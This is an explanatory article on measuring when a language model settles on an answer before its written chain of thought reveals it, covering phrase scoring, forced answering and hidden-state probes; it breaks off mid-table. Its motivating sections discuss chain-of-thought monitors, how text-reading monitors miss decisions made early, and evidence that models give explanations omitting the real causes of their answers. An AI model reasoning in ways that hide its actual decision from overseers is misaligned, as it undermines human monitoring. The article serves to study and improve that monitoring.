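# Detecting when a language model settles on an answer before its written reasoning shows it

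## What is being dated: the internal answer and the written one

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before giving an answer. A model may settle on that answer internally before the text shows it. Researchers can often tell which answer is coming well before it appears, either by examining the model's internal numbers or by interrupting it partway. In a small literature, mostly from 2026 and mostly on open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), researchers have tried to date the moment when the internal answer settles.

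For example, a model might receive a question with four options, A to D, and reason for about 400 tokens. At each token, a researcher applies a readout, meaning any procedure that estimates the model's answer at that point. From token 60 onward, the readout ranks B first. The text first gives B at token 400. The model may have decided at token 60 and written the next 340 tokens without using them to choose its answer, but these two numbers aren't enough to establish that.

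### How a model writes

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. A selection rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can diverge at any token and end in different answers.

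The probability of a longer phrase is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second given the first, and so on. So at token 60 the model already assigns some probability to "the answer is B", and to the same phrase with A, C or D, whatever it goes on to write. Researchers can measure these probabilities before the text shows an answer.

Each of these predictions comes out of a stack of layers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small open-weight model that is the main model in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has 36 layers. Every token position starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token, and every layer adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, writes this as a running sum, in which the vector leaving a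 layer equals the vector that entered it plus the outputs of an attention module and a small feed-forward network. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward network transforms the information already at each position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The model turns the last layer's hidden state at the newest position into probabilities for the next token.

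When a 36-layer model writes a 400-token chain of reasoning, it produces 14,400 hidden states, one per layer for each token. Most of the information in those states never reaches the text directly. Attention also lets later positions use the hidden states of earlier ones, so information that arose at token 60 can still be available at token 300 even if the text in between never mentions it.

The chain of thought is ordinary output, produced by the same token-by-token loop as the rest of the model's text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses the term for the text a model emits on its way to answering a complex query. The written reasoning is useful because each token goes back in as input, so every later step can use a subtotal written at token 200. This is one reason to doubt that the 340 tokens in the example contributed nothing.

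A researcher also cannot settle the matter by asking the model afterwards. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates this with a guessing game in which a model agrees to think of a secret number, plays along, and finally reveals it. Suppose a researcher repeats the game many times, selecting tokens deterministically until the reveal and sampling randomly only for the reveal itself. If one run ends in 7 and another in 4, neither number can have been a secret choice specific to its run, because the model's state was identical in every run until the last reply. The request to reveal the number also adds tokens, which creates a new state. Similarly, a model's report that it favoured B all along is not, by itself, evidence about its state at token 60.

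### Why anyone wants the date

People read models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as a boon for safety researchers, and developers now commonly use one AI system to review another's actions and reasoning text. But researchers have questioned for years whether that text can be trusted. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) among the studies in which models gave plausible explanations that left out the real causes of their answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) still recommended investing in reading the reasoning, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might not last.

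By the end of 2026, several of the traits on which monitoring relies were weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests new models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. One of their tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve with no written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests had solved problems that would take about six. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where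 misbehaviour needs long reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more capable, though it calls its own measures imperfect proxies.

This evidence suggests that a strong model has more capacity to reach an answer before writing it down. Long gaps between the two could therefore occur on harder questions than they do in the smaller open-weight models whose internals researchers can examine. None of the evidence shows when a model commits to an answer.

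During the gap, a monitor sees text that reads like open deliberation, though the model may have already settled on its answer. If B were an action someone wanted to stop, a monitor that reads only text would detect it 340 tokens later than a good readout could. Detecting the answer early could also save compute, since generating the remaining tokens may be a waste if the answer really has settled. Both motives apply even if the model isn't hiding anything. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary of the Boppana paper by the company where most of its authors work, explicitly declines to call the mismatch deception. Training rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, so the text has to be useful to the model but not informative to a reader.

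### Four choices behind every date

"Token 60" looks like a property of the model. It depends just as much on choices the researcher made.

One choice is whether to track the model's final answer or the correct one. Suppose the model in the example ends up answering B, but the benchmark's key gives C. A readout that tracks the final answer dates the commitment to token 60, while one that looks for the correct answer may find nothing, or may find C in the hidden states of a model that never writes it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish both answers from the probabilities that the model currently assigns to each option. The difference between final and correct answers is easy to miss on easy benchmarks, because a model that gets 95% of questions right gives almost the same answers as the key. It matters for the remaining 5%, which may be the cases most important for monitoring.

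The choice of readout also matters. A researcher can score each possible answer by its probability, cut the chain off and make the model answer at once (forced answering), let it continue several times from the same point and count the final answers (free continuation), or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from hidden states. These methods can disagree at the same token without any of them being faulty. For example, forced answering measures the model's best guess at that point, while free continuation measures where its reasoning leads. At token 60, the model might answer B when cut off, yet finish on B only half the time and on C the other half when allowed to continue.

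The date can depend heavily on the rule for "settled". Suppose the readout gives B 35% at token 60, with C just behind at 30%, and B then passes 50% at token 140 and 90% at token 250. The rule "B leads from here on" gives a date of token 60, while "B has at least 90% from here on" gives token 250. With two options, a single number shows how far ahead the leader is, but Zhang and colleagues point out that with more than two, a rule has to specify what it means by stable: the same answer staying on top, a sufficient margin over the runner-up, or low entropy, which means that the probability is concentrated on few options. Margin and entropy can rank the same two moments in opposite order. With four options, if B has 50%, C has 45% and the other two share the rest, the margin is only 5 points, but the entropy is fairly low because two options have almost no probability. If B has 40% and each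 of the others has 20%, the margin is 20 points, but the entropy is higher. Any rule that includes "from here on" can be applied only after the chain is complete, because at token 60 an observer can't know whether B will keep its lead.

The choice of what counts as the text showing the answer gets the least attention. A parser that searches for a fixed phrase finds "The answer is B" at token 400. A person might have inferred B at token 385, from a remark that only the second option remains. Someone who knows the subject could finish a half-written calculation at token 300 and arrive at B, but then the answer came partly from the reader. Boppana and colleagues use a second language model as the reader and let it return "N/A" when the partial text does not suffice, so that it is less likely to work out the answer itself.

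The answer onset is the first token at which a reader or parser can identify the answer from the text. The commitment step is the first token or step at which the internal answer counts as settled under the stated rule. The lead is the answer onset minus the commitment step. In the example, it is 400 − 60 = 340 tokens. For the same model and text, it is 385 − 250 = 135 tokens with the 90% rule and the human reader.

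### What "the model has decided" can mean

Even with the four choices fixed, there are at least four claims that someone might make about token 60, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | In the example | What it takes to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the answer is present | The state at token 60 carries something that points to B | A readout that beats guessing on chains outside its training data |
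| The answer is currently preferred | At token 60 the model favours B over A, C and D | The model's own answer probabilities, or its answer on interruption |
| The preference is stable | B stays ahead from token 60 to token 400 | The same readout at every later token |
| The state controls the outcome | Altering the preference for B in that state would alter the final answer | An intervention on the state, followed by a check of what the model then answers |

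A stable preference for B implies a current one, and a current preference for B implies that information about B is present. Neither implication holds in reverse. For example, by token 60 the model may have worked out a unit conversion that rules out every option except B, but not yet used it. A probe could learn the connection between the conversion and B and predict B, while the model, if interrupted, would still pick C. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that later layers may be unable to use information that a probe can decode. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats probing as a measure of what information is available in a hidden state, whether or not the model uses it.

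None of the other claims implies control, and loose talk about decisions is most misleading on this point. Suppose the question is a sum, and the model nearly always gets sums of this kind right. B may then lead from token 60 because almost every likely continuation passes through arithmetic that yields B. The preference is stable and the forecast is good, but the arithmetic at tokens 100 to 350 may still produce the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe their measure as closer to a forecast than to a belief, and they say that a preference which settles early does not prove the later text causally irrelevant.

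Settling on an answer is also different from the answer being determined. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole text, so in one sense B was fixed before the first token. Restarting the model greedily from any point on its own greedy path reproduces the same ending, so using this agreement as a test would date every commitment to token zero. Zhang and colleagues dismiss such agreement as a tautology.

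### What a readout's success and failure show

When a readout succeeds at token 60, the information it needed was present by token 60. To count as successful, a readout has to beat simple baselines over many chains, because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a readout that has only learned that B is a common answer will be right more often than that.

The readout method also has to be simple. The question alone determines the correct answer, so the information is in a sense present before the model writes anything, and a powerful enough solver could extract it from the prompt. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes the concern that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use. *Representation in large language models* reports one remedy, which is to prefer the smallest probes that still succeed.

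A readout's failure to find an answer is much weaker evidence, because a readout can detect only information in a particular form and in particular places, and the answer may be somewhere else. Boppana and colleagues found that probes reading the hidden state of a single token did little better than chance, while probes that could weigh hidden states from across the whole prefix (the chain of thought up to the point in question) recovered the final answer. If they had tried only single-token probes, they might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

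If a readout finds B at token 60, the information is present by token 60 at the latest. A better readout might find B at token 20, but one that fails to find it until token 100 does not make the date later. A date for the model's preference is not a limit of this kind, because a second readout may measure a different kind of preference and give an earlier or later date.

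## Scoring the model's possible answers at every token

The most direct method compares the probabilities the model already assigns, at every token, to the sentences that could state an answer. It needs no trained classifier and doesn't interrupt the model. Zhang and colleagues used this comparison to define commitment. They tested their definition on yes/no questions, where the comparison gives one number per token.

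### From answer phrases to one number

The researcher lists the possible answers and, for each one, the phrases that would express it. If the question is whether a sum is even, the phrases might be "Verdict: yes" and "Verdict: no". The researcher then scores each phrase as if it came next in the text. Natural logarithms turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum:

S(phrase) = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + …

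Every term also depends on the question and on all the text so far. The next step pools phrases that mean the same answer, by adding their probabilities and taking the logarithm again:

S(answer) = log [ exp S(phrase 1) + exp S(phrase 2) + … ]

Unless probabilities are pooled across wordings, an answer with several common wordings can lose to an answer with only one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability even though they express the same idea. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and the model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint" as the first token, 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St". The right answer had about 0.50 in all, but greedy decoding picked "Mos", the start of a competing answer, because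 it was the most probable single token at 0.312.

The last step rescales the scores so that the probabilities of the listed answers add up to one:

P(answer) = exp S(answer) ÷ the sum of exp S over all listed answers

Rescaling the answers' probabilities to sum to 1 leaves out everything else the model might write, which early in a chain of reasoning has nearly all the probability. Halfway through an addition, "Verdict: yes" might have a one-in-a-million chance of coming next, and "Verdict: no" one in eight million. The rescaled probability of yes is then 8/9, or 0.89, even though the model is almost certain to write another digit.

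With only two answers, a single number carries all of this information:

δ = S(yes) − S(no)

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−δ))

This δ is the log-odds of yes. It is positive when yes is more likely, negative when no is more likely, and zero when they are equally likely. In the example it is log 8, or about 2.1.

If each answer has one phrase and the two phrases differ only in the last word, the probability of writing "Verdict:" appears in both scores and cancels, so δ equals the log-odds of "yes" against "no" after "Verdict:". Scoring the whole line is therefore close to cutting the reasoning off and asking for a verdict, except that the model generates nothing. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explicitly ask for the answer by appending a short request after each reasoning step, then compare the first tokens of the options. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot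 Classifiers*, generalise this approach by scoring only the tokens at which the listed labels diverge. On text classification without chain of thought, this cut the number of decoding steps by 88–96% for the three largest label sets, and average accuracy stayed at 72.3%.

Answers of unequal length are harder to compare because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so summing the tokens' log-probabilities favours short answers. In *Learning When to Sample*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) score every multiple-choice option after each sentence of reasoning and divide the sum by the number of tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) showed in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* that averaging has its own bias. In the label "Business & Finance", the last word is nearly certain once the model has written the rest, which raises the average,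 and the model they tested chose such labels too often. Cook and Song found that summing and averaging gave the same accuracy with plain-text labels, but averaging lowered accuracy by about three percentage points when the label sat inside JSON, a structured data format. Zhang and colleagues use the sum because they want the probability of a complete phrase, which an average does not measure. The choice hardly matters for "yes" and "no", but for options several words long it could change when the model appears to have settled on an answer.

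### Dating a single run

To locate the commitment step from the δ values, Zhang and colleagues use a parser to find the answer onset and set a margin, γ. The commitment step is the earliest token before the onset at which the final answer leads with |δ| ≥ γ and stays ahead at every later token up to the onset.

The main experiments use γ = 2, which corresponds to a projected probability of 0.88 for the leading answer. Here is an invented run in which the model writes "yes" at token 11:

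| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | −0.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| P(yes) | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Token 2 has a large enough margin, but it doesn't count because "no" scores higher at token 4. "Yes" scores higher from token 5 onward, but its margin at token 5 is only 0.9, which is too small. Token 6 is the first to meet every condition, so it is the commitment step, and the lead is 11 − 6 = 5 tokens.

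At token 8 the model is back to 57% for yes, but the run still counts as committed because the margin has to reach γ only at the commitment step. After that, the leading answer just has to stay the same. The rule therefore finds the last change of leader and then the first token after it where the margin reaches γ, which is possible only in hindsight. A later section covers whether anyone can detect commitment live.

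*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires one answer to stay above the threshold until the end. It estimates the probabilities by sampling continuations instead of scoring phrases. With a threshold of 0.88, this rule would give the invented run a different date, token 9, for a lead of 2. The rule also works with any number of answers, but it gives no date if the probability dips below the threshold at the last moment.

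### Why replaying a greedy run proves nothing

Restarting a greedy run from its own prefix can't show when the model committed to an answer, because the replay always reaches the same ending. Given the same prefix, the model computes the same probabilities and picks the same token at every step. A chain that argues for "no" and reverses itself at token 200 would seem settled at token 60, because a replay from there reproduces the reversal. The δ score avoids this problem because it compares phrases that the model is not about to write, and the decoding rule doesn't force that comparison to agree with the eventual ending.

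In practice, replays sometimes diverge for reasons unrelated to commitment. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the same prompt and hardware in two 16-bit number formats and got different greedy outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs also diverge when the type or number of graphics processors changes, because tiny rounding errors can swap the two most probable tokens. A different output may therefore show only that the arithmetic changed, and a matching one is uninformative.

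### The experiment on Qwen3-4B

Zhang and colleagues needed tasks in which the model does some visible work and then states its verdict at a predictable place. In their basic task, Qwen3-4B-Instruct is given four numbers and must say whether their sum is even. It must fill in a template of exactly five lines: the sum of the first pair, the sum of the second pair, the total, whether the total is even or odd, and the verdict. One variant rewords the prompt and relabels the lines. Another replaces "yes" and "no" with "affirmative" and "negative". The last changes the question to whether the first pair has a larger sum than the second.

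All runs used greedy decoding on a version of the model with its parameters compressed to 4 bits each. The researchers scored all 15,597 positions before the answer onset. The table gives lengths in tokens, with 95% intervals for the mean leads in brackets. The researchers computed these intervals by resampling whole runs, because neighbouring tokens in a run are not independent evidence.

| Condition | Runs | Mean answer onset | Mean lead, main experiment | Mean lead, parser-clean replication |
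|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 | 43.09 | 17.41 (14.90–20.19) | 3.50 (3.19–3.78) |
| Parity, reworded prompt | 96 | 53.76 | 19.69 (16.61–22.83) | 4.74 (3.95–5.65) |
| Parity, other answer words | 96 | 41.25 | 17.19 (14.58–20.05) | 4.22 (3.90–4.55) |
| Comparison of two sums | 64 | 36.55 | 31.10 (28.33–33.60) | 13.72 (10.78–16.52) |

In the main experiment, every parity run and 97% of the comparison runs had a commitment step before the onset. The median lead on parity was 10 tokens with the basic template, 10 with the reworded prompt and 9 with the other answer words. The means overstate the typical lead because some runs settled much earlier, and part of that may be luck. With two options, an arbitrary early lean will match the final answer about half the time, and the rule counts it as a commitment if no flip follows.

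A reader could also tell the answer before the parser detects it, so a lead of 10 tokens doesn't mean the answer was hidden from a reader for all 10. The fourth line of the parity template says whether the total is even or odd, which determines the verdict, but the parser takes the verdict only from the fifth line. The total is finished on the third line, about eight words, symbols and line breaks before the word "yes" or "no", or roughly ten tokens. The median lead is therefore about what one would expect if the model's preference settled just as it finished writing the total, when any reader could work out the answer as well.

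In the comparison task, by contrast, the median lead among correct runs was 36 tokens, with the answer onset at about token 36 or 37. In a typical correct run, then, the preference had settled almost as soon as the model began to write, before it had written either sum. A plausible reason is that a rough estimate is often enough to compare two sums, while parity depends on the last digit of every number.

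The parser-clean replication used stricter templates, and the researchers checked that the parser could read the outputs before they began scoring, to rule out bias from unreadable runs. The leads on parity fell from 17–20 tokens in the main experiment to 4 or 5. Such bias can't explain the drop, because the parser had also read every output in the main experiment. Shorter answers can't explain it either, at least in the basic condition, where the mean onset hardly moved (42.70, against 43.09). The researchers attribute the difference to the layout of the templates and warn against treating any number of tokens as a property of the model. The new leads on parity are hardly longer than a line such as "Verdict: yes". The comparison task kept a lead of almost 14 tokens, so it is better evidence for early commitment.

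The threshold affects the lead much less than the layout does. With γ = 8, which requires a projected probability of 0.9997, the leads in the main experiment were still 13.67, 15.27 and 16.17 tokens in the three parity conditions and 20.83 in the comparison task. Leads were also positive in three other open-weight models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. For two of these, the researchers had to loosen the parser for the reworded prompt because the models wrote a label such as "line5:" before the answer.

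Ten of the 64 comparison runs in the main experiment ended in a wrong answer. Eight of those had committed to it in advance, with a mean lead of 18.63 tokens, and the other two never met the conditions for commitment. So δ tracks the answer the model is going to give, whether or not it is correct. Just before the onset, however, the wrong runs had an average margin of 6.22, against 13.75 for the correct runs, and their leading answer had changed 5.5 times on average, against 0.74. This suggests that an unsteady δ might be a warning sign of an error, but ten wrong answers are too few to say how reliable it is.

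### Recovering δ from hidden states

Computing δ takes extra passes through the model at every token. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether δ can be predicted from the hidden states that the model has already produced. They used ridge regression, which predicts a value as a weighted sum of inputs and penalises large weights, to predict δ at the newest token from that token's hidden state at layer 21 of 36. They held out whole runs for testing.

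Within each condition, predicted δ correlated strongly with actual δ, at 0.955 on the basic parity task, 0.950 with the reworded prompt and 0.929 with the other answer words. One probe trained on all three conditions did about as well, and eight training runs were enough for a strong result. Layers 20 to 23 all gave similar correlations, so the result didn't depend on choosing layer 21.

Despite these correlations, commitment steps computed from the probe's estimates were off by 4 to 7 tokens on average, which is around half the median lead or more. A high correlation also doesn't show that the probe detects only the preference. Its estimates could partly reflect how far along the template the model is, or which candidate the model is about to name. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) isolates this last confound, which a later section discusses.

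The probe mostly failed to transfer to a new prompt. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on the other conditions and tested it on the reworded prompt, the correlation dropped to 0.44, or to 0.38 with several layers as input. Where |δ| was at least 5, the layer-21 probe identified the leading answer 99% of the time when trained and tested on the same condition, but only 70% of the time after transfer. Changing the answer words reduced the correlation less, to between 0.70 and 0.73.

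A probe trained on the reworded prompt still finds the information, but it lies along a different direction in the hidden state. Shifting and rescaling the hidden states didn't make the probe transfer, though the researchers leave open that a more flexible alignment might. Anyone using such a probe as a monitor would have to retrain it, or at least recheck it, for every new prompt format. Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction moved δ a little but did not reliably change the final answer.

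### How the phrases and tasks limit the result

Everything so far depends on the list of answer phrases. In the parser-clean replication, Zhang and colleagues scored the same positions with bare labels ("yes") and with the full final line ("Verdict: yes"). The two versions of δ correlated at 0.994 or higher in every condition, but with the reworded prompt, the leading answer differed between them at 11% of positions.

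Both can be true because correlation ignores constant offsets. If one set of phrases adds 0.5 to every δ, the correlation is still perfect, but every δ between −0.5 and 0 changes sign. Individual words seem to have such offsets. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that the words "yes" and "no" strongly bias a model's verdict near a tie, but that this bias vanishes when one verdict is clearly ahead. A bias near a tie can shift the measured commitment step, because that step depends on the last change of leader, which happens where δ crosses zero.

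Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense correct for such preferences by dividing each label's probability by its probability after an empty or meaningless input. In their classification tests with a few examples in the prompt, combining this correction with length averaging beat the next-best method by about 7 to 9 points on F1, a score that accounts for both missed and false labels. The equivalent for yes/no questions would be to subtract a baseline δ, which the definition used for Qwen3-4B doesn't do. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that multiple-choice accuracy also depends on whether the space before an answer letter is part of the same token as the letter.

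The tasks are also narrow. The main experiment has only two possible answers, fixed templates and a few dozen tokens of reasoning. Option scores are useful on broader questions too, though the studies that track them there don't try to identify when the model settles on an answer. Yu and colleagues averaged the probability of the final answer over all reasoning steps and used the average to tell right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, this average ranked a right answer above a wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 54% for the entropy of the final output and 50% for guessing.

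Models that reason at length may not settle on an answer ahead of their text as regularly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) also identifies in hindsight when a model settled, but it studies models that reason at length about which action to take. The preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, and only 37% of decisions settled before the text first mentioned a deciding action.

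## Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer

Scoring answer phrases requires a list of possible answers, which is impractical when the answer could be any number. Forced answering, also called early answering, avoids the need for a list by stopping the model partway through its reasoning and making it answer immediately.

The researcher splits a complete chain of thought into steps, usually sentences. The researcher then takes each prefix of the chain, adds the marker that closes the model's reasoning block and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model fill in the rest. Each forced answer is generated separately, so the original chain never changes. A chain of 40 sentences yields 41 forced answers, including one with no reasoning. If the model answers 12 for the first nine prefixes, then 35, and then 70 from sentence 23 to the end, its forced answer settled at sentence 23.

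Most researchers also record a probability. For questions with options A to D, Boppana and colleagues take the model's scores for the four letters when it must answer and rescale them to sum to one. They also point out that the model runs a few more passes between the cut and its answer, and can use these to gather information from every layer at every earlier position. A forced answer can therefore include a little computation done after the cut.

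### From a test of faithfulness to a dating method

The method goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to know how much reasoning is post hoc, meaning written after the conclusion is already certain, and did not try to find when the model settled on its answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tests and sampled 100 chains of thought per question. They cut each chain after every sentence and asked the model for the single most likely answer at each cut.

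For each test, they plotted how often the forced answer matched the answer after the full chain, against the fraction of the chain the model had seen. The area above this curve is zero if the answer never changes, and it grows the longer the forced answers disagree with the final one. It was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, 0.12 on MMLU and 0.02 on easy grade-school science questions. Reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three tests with the smallest areas.

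Reasoning could change answers without making them much more accurate. LogiQA, a logic test, had the second-largest area at 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy on it by only about one percentage point. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. A plausible reason is that the larger model could already answer more of the questions without reasoning.

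These chains averaged four sentences, which leaves about five points in each chain where the method could place the model's decision. The area is an average over many chains, so it doesn't show when the model settled on its answer in any single one. Current reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens, so cutting their reasoning in the same way gives a much finer timeline.

### Making the model stop

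Closing the reasoning block doesn't always stop the reasoning. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports that models often keep reasoning after the inserted marker, correcting themselves at length, and then write a second marker of their own. A researcher who records the answer after that would date it too early, because the model needed reasoning that the prefix didn't contain. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by excluding every continuation that doesn't answer immediately. A tight length limit also helps, such as the 48 tokens that Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) allow in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*.

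The added words could also influence the answer. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) tests this by comparing two prompts. One has the model announce, "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem," and the other is worded less excitedly. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their own tests that the wording matters little. When a cut-off chain produced an answer even without the forcing text, the answers with and without it were either both correct or both incorrect 85.7% of the time. That is reassuring for an average over hundreds of chains, but a disagreement in one case out of seven could easily change the estimate of when a single chain settled on its answer.

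Widely spaced cuts can miss an answer that the model holds only briefly. Zhou and colleagues counted the chains that gave a correct forced answer early on but ended with a wrong one. Among 240 chains, they found five when cutting every 1,024 or 512 tokens and seven when cutting every 256. The counts are small, but they differ in the expected direction.

### The largest jump in confidence

In June 2026, researchers used forced answering to argue that a reasoning model usually settles on its answer in one abrupt step, which they call the commitment boundary. They tested three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B, on four benchmarks: MATH-500 and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions).

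After each sentence, they recorded the forced answer and a step confidence, which is the probability of the first token of the model's own final answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence at which this confidence rises most. They also sorted the sentences into three stages. In the final-guess stage, the forced answer matches the final answer. In the mid-guess stage, the model gives a different answer with some confidence. Everything else is the no-guess stage, in which the forced answer is missing or little better than noise. The threshold for "some confidence" is the midpoint between the confidence with no reasoning, p₀, and with the whole chain, pₙ:

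τ = p₀ + 0.5 × (pₙ − p₀)

Here is an invented run that ends in the answer 70, on a model that writes numbers one digit at a time:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 12 | 12 | 35 | 35 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Confidence in that answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Step confidence (first digit is 7) | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
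| Stage | none | none | mid | mid | final | final | final |

The threshold is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.49, so 35 counts as a mid-guess and 12 doesn't. The boundary is sentence 4, where step confidence rises by 0.75.

In the real traces, the largest jump was about 4.6 times the second largest, which is the main evidence for an abrupt transition. But random noise also has a largest jump, and a later section covers how to allow for that. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on task difficulty. It came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in gemma-4-26B and after 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b, so gemma-4-26B wrote at least three quarters of its reasoning after its forced answer had settled.

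Sentences opening with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader could not have found the boundary from the tone of the text. Roughly 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" both before and after it.

A jump in confidence in a mid-guess would rarely be mistaken for the boundary, because step confidence tracks only the final answer. In the invented run, the model's confidence in 35 jumps at sentence 2, while step confidence slips from 0.06 to 0.05. The exception is a mid-guess that shares its first token with the final answer. If the model had guessed 75 instead of 35, step confidence would have jumped at sentence 2, placing the boundary two sentences too early. The researchers discarded traces with such collisions. They discarded 8–9% of each model's traces overall, but 57% of gemma-4-26B's traces on AIME 2025, so the result for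 that model and benchmark is based on fewer than half of the traces.

Discarding collisions doesn't fix another weakness in the rule. A model might jump to 70, move away from it, and drift back in small steps. The largest jump would then mark when the model first reached 70, before it had settled on that answer.

Another filter has a larger effect on the measured commitment points. The researchers kept only traces in which the model did better with its reasoning than without it. This removes every question the model could already answer correctly at the start, which is where it commits earliest. The reported positions therefore describe only problems on which the model needed to reason, and an average over all questions would be earlier. The filter also seems to remove chains that end in a wrong answer, so the results provide little evidence about how models commit to mistakes.

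*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports a less abrupt change in one of the same models, gpt-oss-20b. The model had to choose one of four moves in a small grid world, and the researchers forced a choice at many points in its reasoning. Its preferred move settled at a median of 49% of the way through, within the 43–68% range above. Where the text explicitly committed to a move, the preference measured by forcing had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. But the average probability of the eventual move rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter.

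Averaging could produce some of that slope, because the average climbs smoothly if each decision jumps at a different moment. But averaging can't explain the six changes of preference per decision mentioned earlier. Abrupt commitment may be typical of problems with one answer that the model has to derive, and less so of choices where it can prefer one of a few options from the start.

### Finding the boundary while the model is still writing

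The largest jump can be identified only once the chain is complete, so the researchers who proposed the boundary trained probes to detect it during generation. Each probe reads the hidden states at the ends of recent sentences and predicts which of the three stages the model is in. On MATH-500, which also supplied the training questions, the best probe for each model signalled the boundary when it occurred or soon after in 93–95% of traces and too early in 5–7%.

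Those figures may make the probes look better than they are. The researchers chose the best of many settings, and for Qwen3-14B the choice looks partly lucky. A probe that looked back over 64 tokens fired early in 5% of traces, but otherwise identical probes with windows of 32 and 128 tokens did so in 16% and 20%. On unfamiliar benchmarks, early firing reached 21% for that model.

Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first final-guess signal saved 39% of its reasoning tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five such signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. With the same probe, the savings were 35% on GPQA-Diamond and 25% on AIME 2025, but only 6% on ZebraLogic, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. The researchers highlight savings of up to 55% with negligible loss, well above any of these results for gpt-oss-20b.

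### The last change of answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, keep the questions that the boundary experiment dropped and use a simpler rule that needs no probabilities. They force an answer after every sentence, call the resulting sequence an answer trajectory, and look for its last switch, the final point at which two neighbouring answers differ. If the answers run C, C, B, C, D, D, D, the last switch is from C to D. If the model gives its final answer from the start, there is no switch.

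Many apparent switches last only a sentence or two. Datta and colleagues smooth these out of the trajectory by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row. Smoothing would remove the brief switch to B. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on four kinds of task, before and after smoothing.

| Task | Traces with no switch | Switches per trace | Tokens after the last switch |
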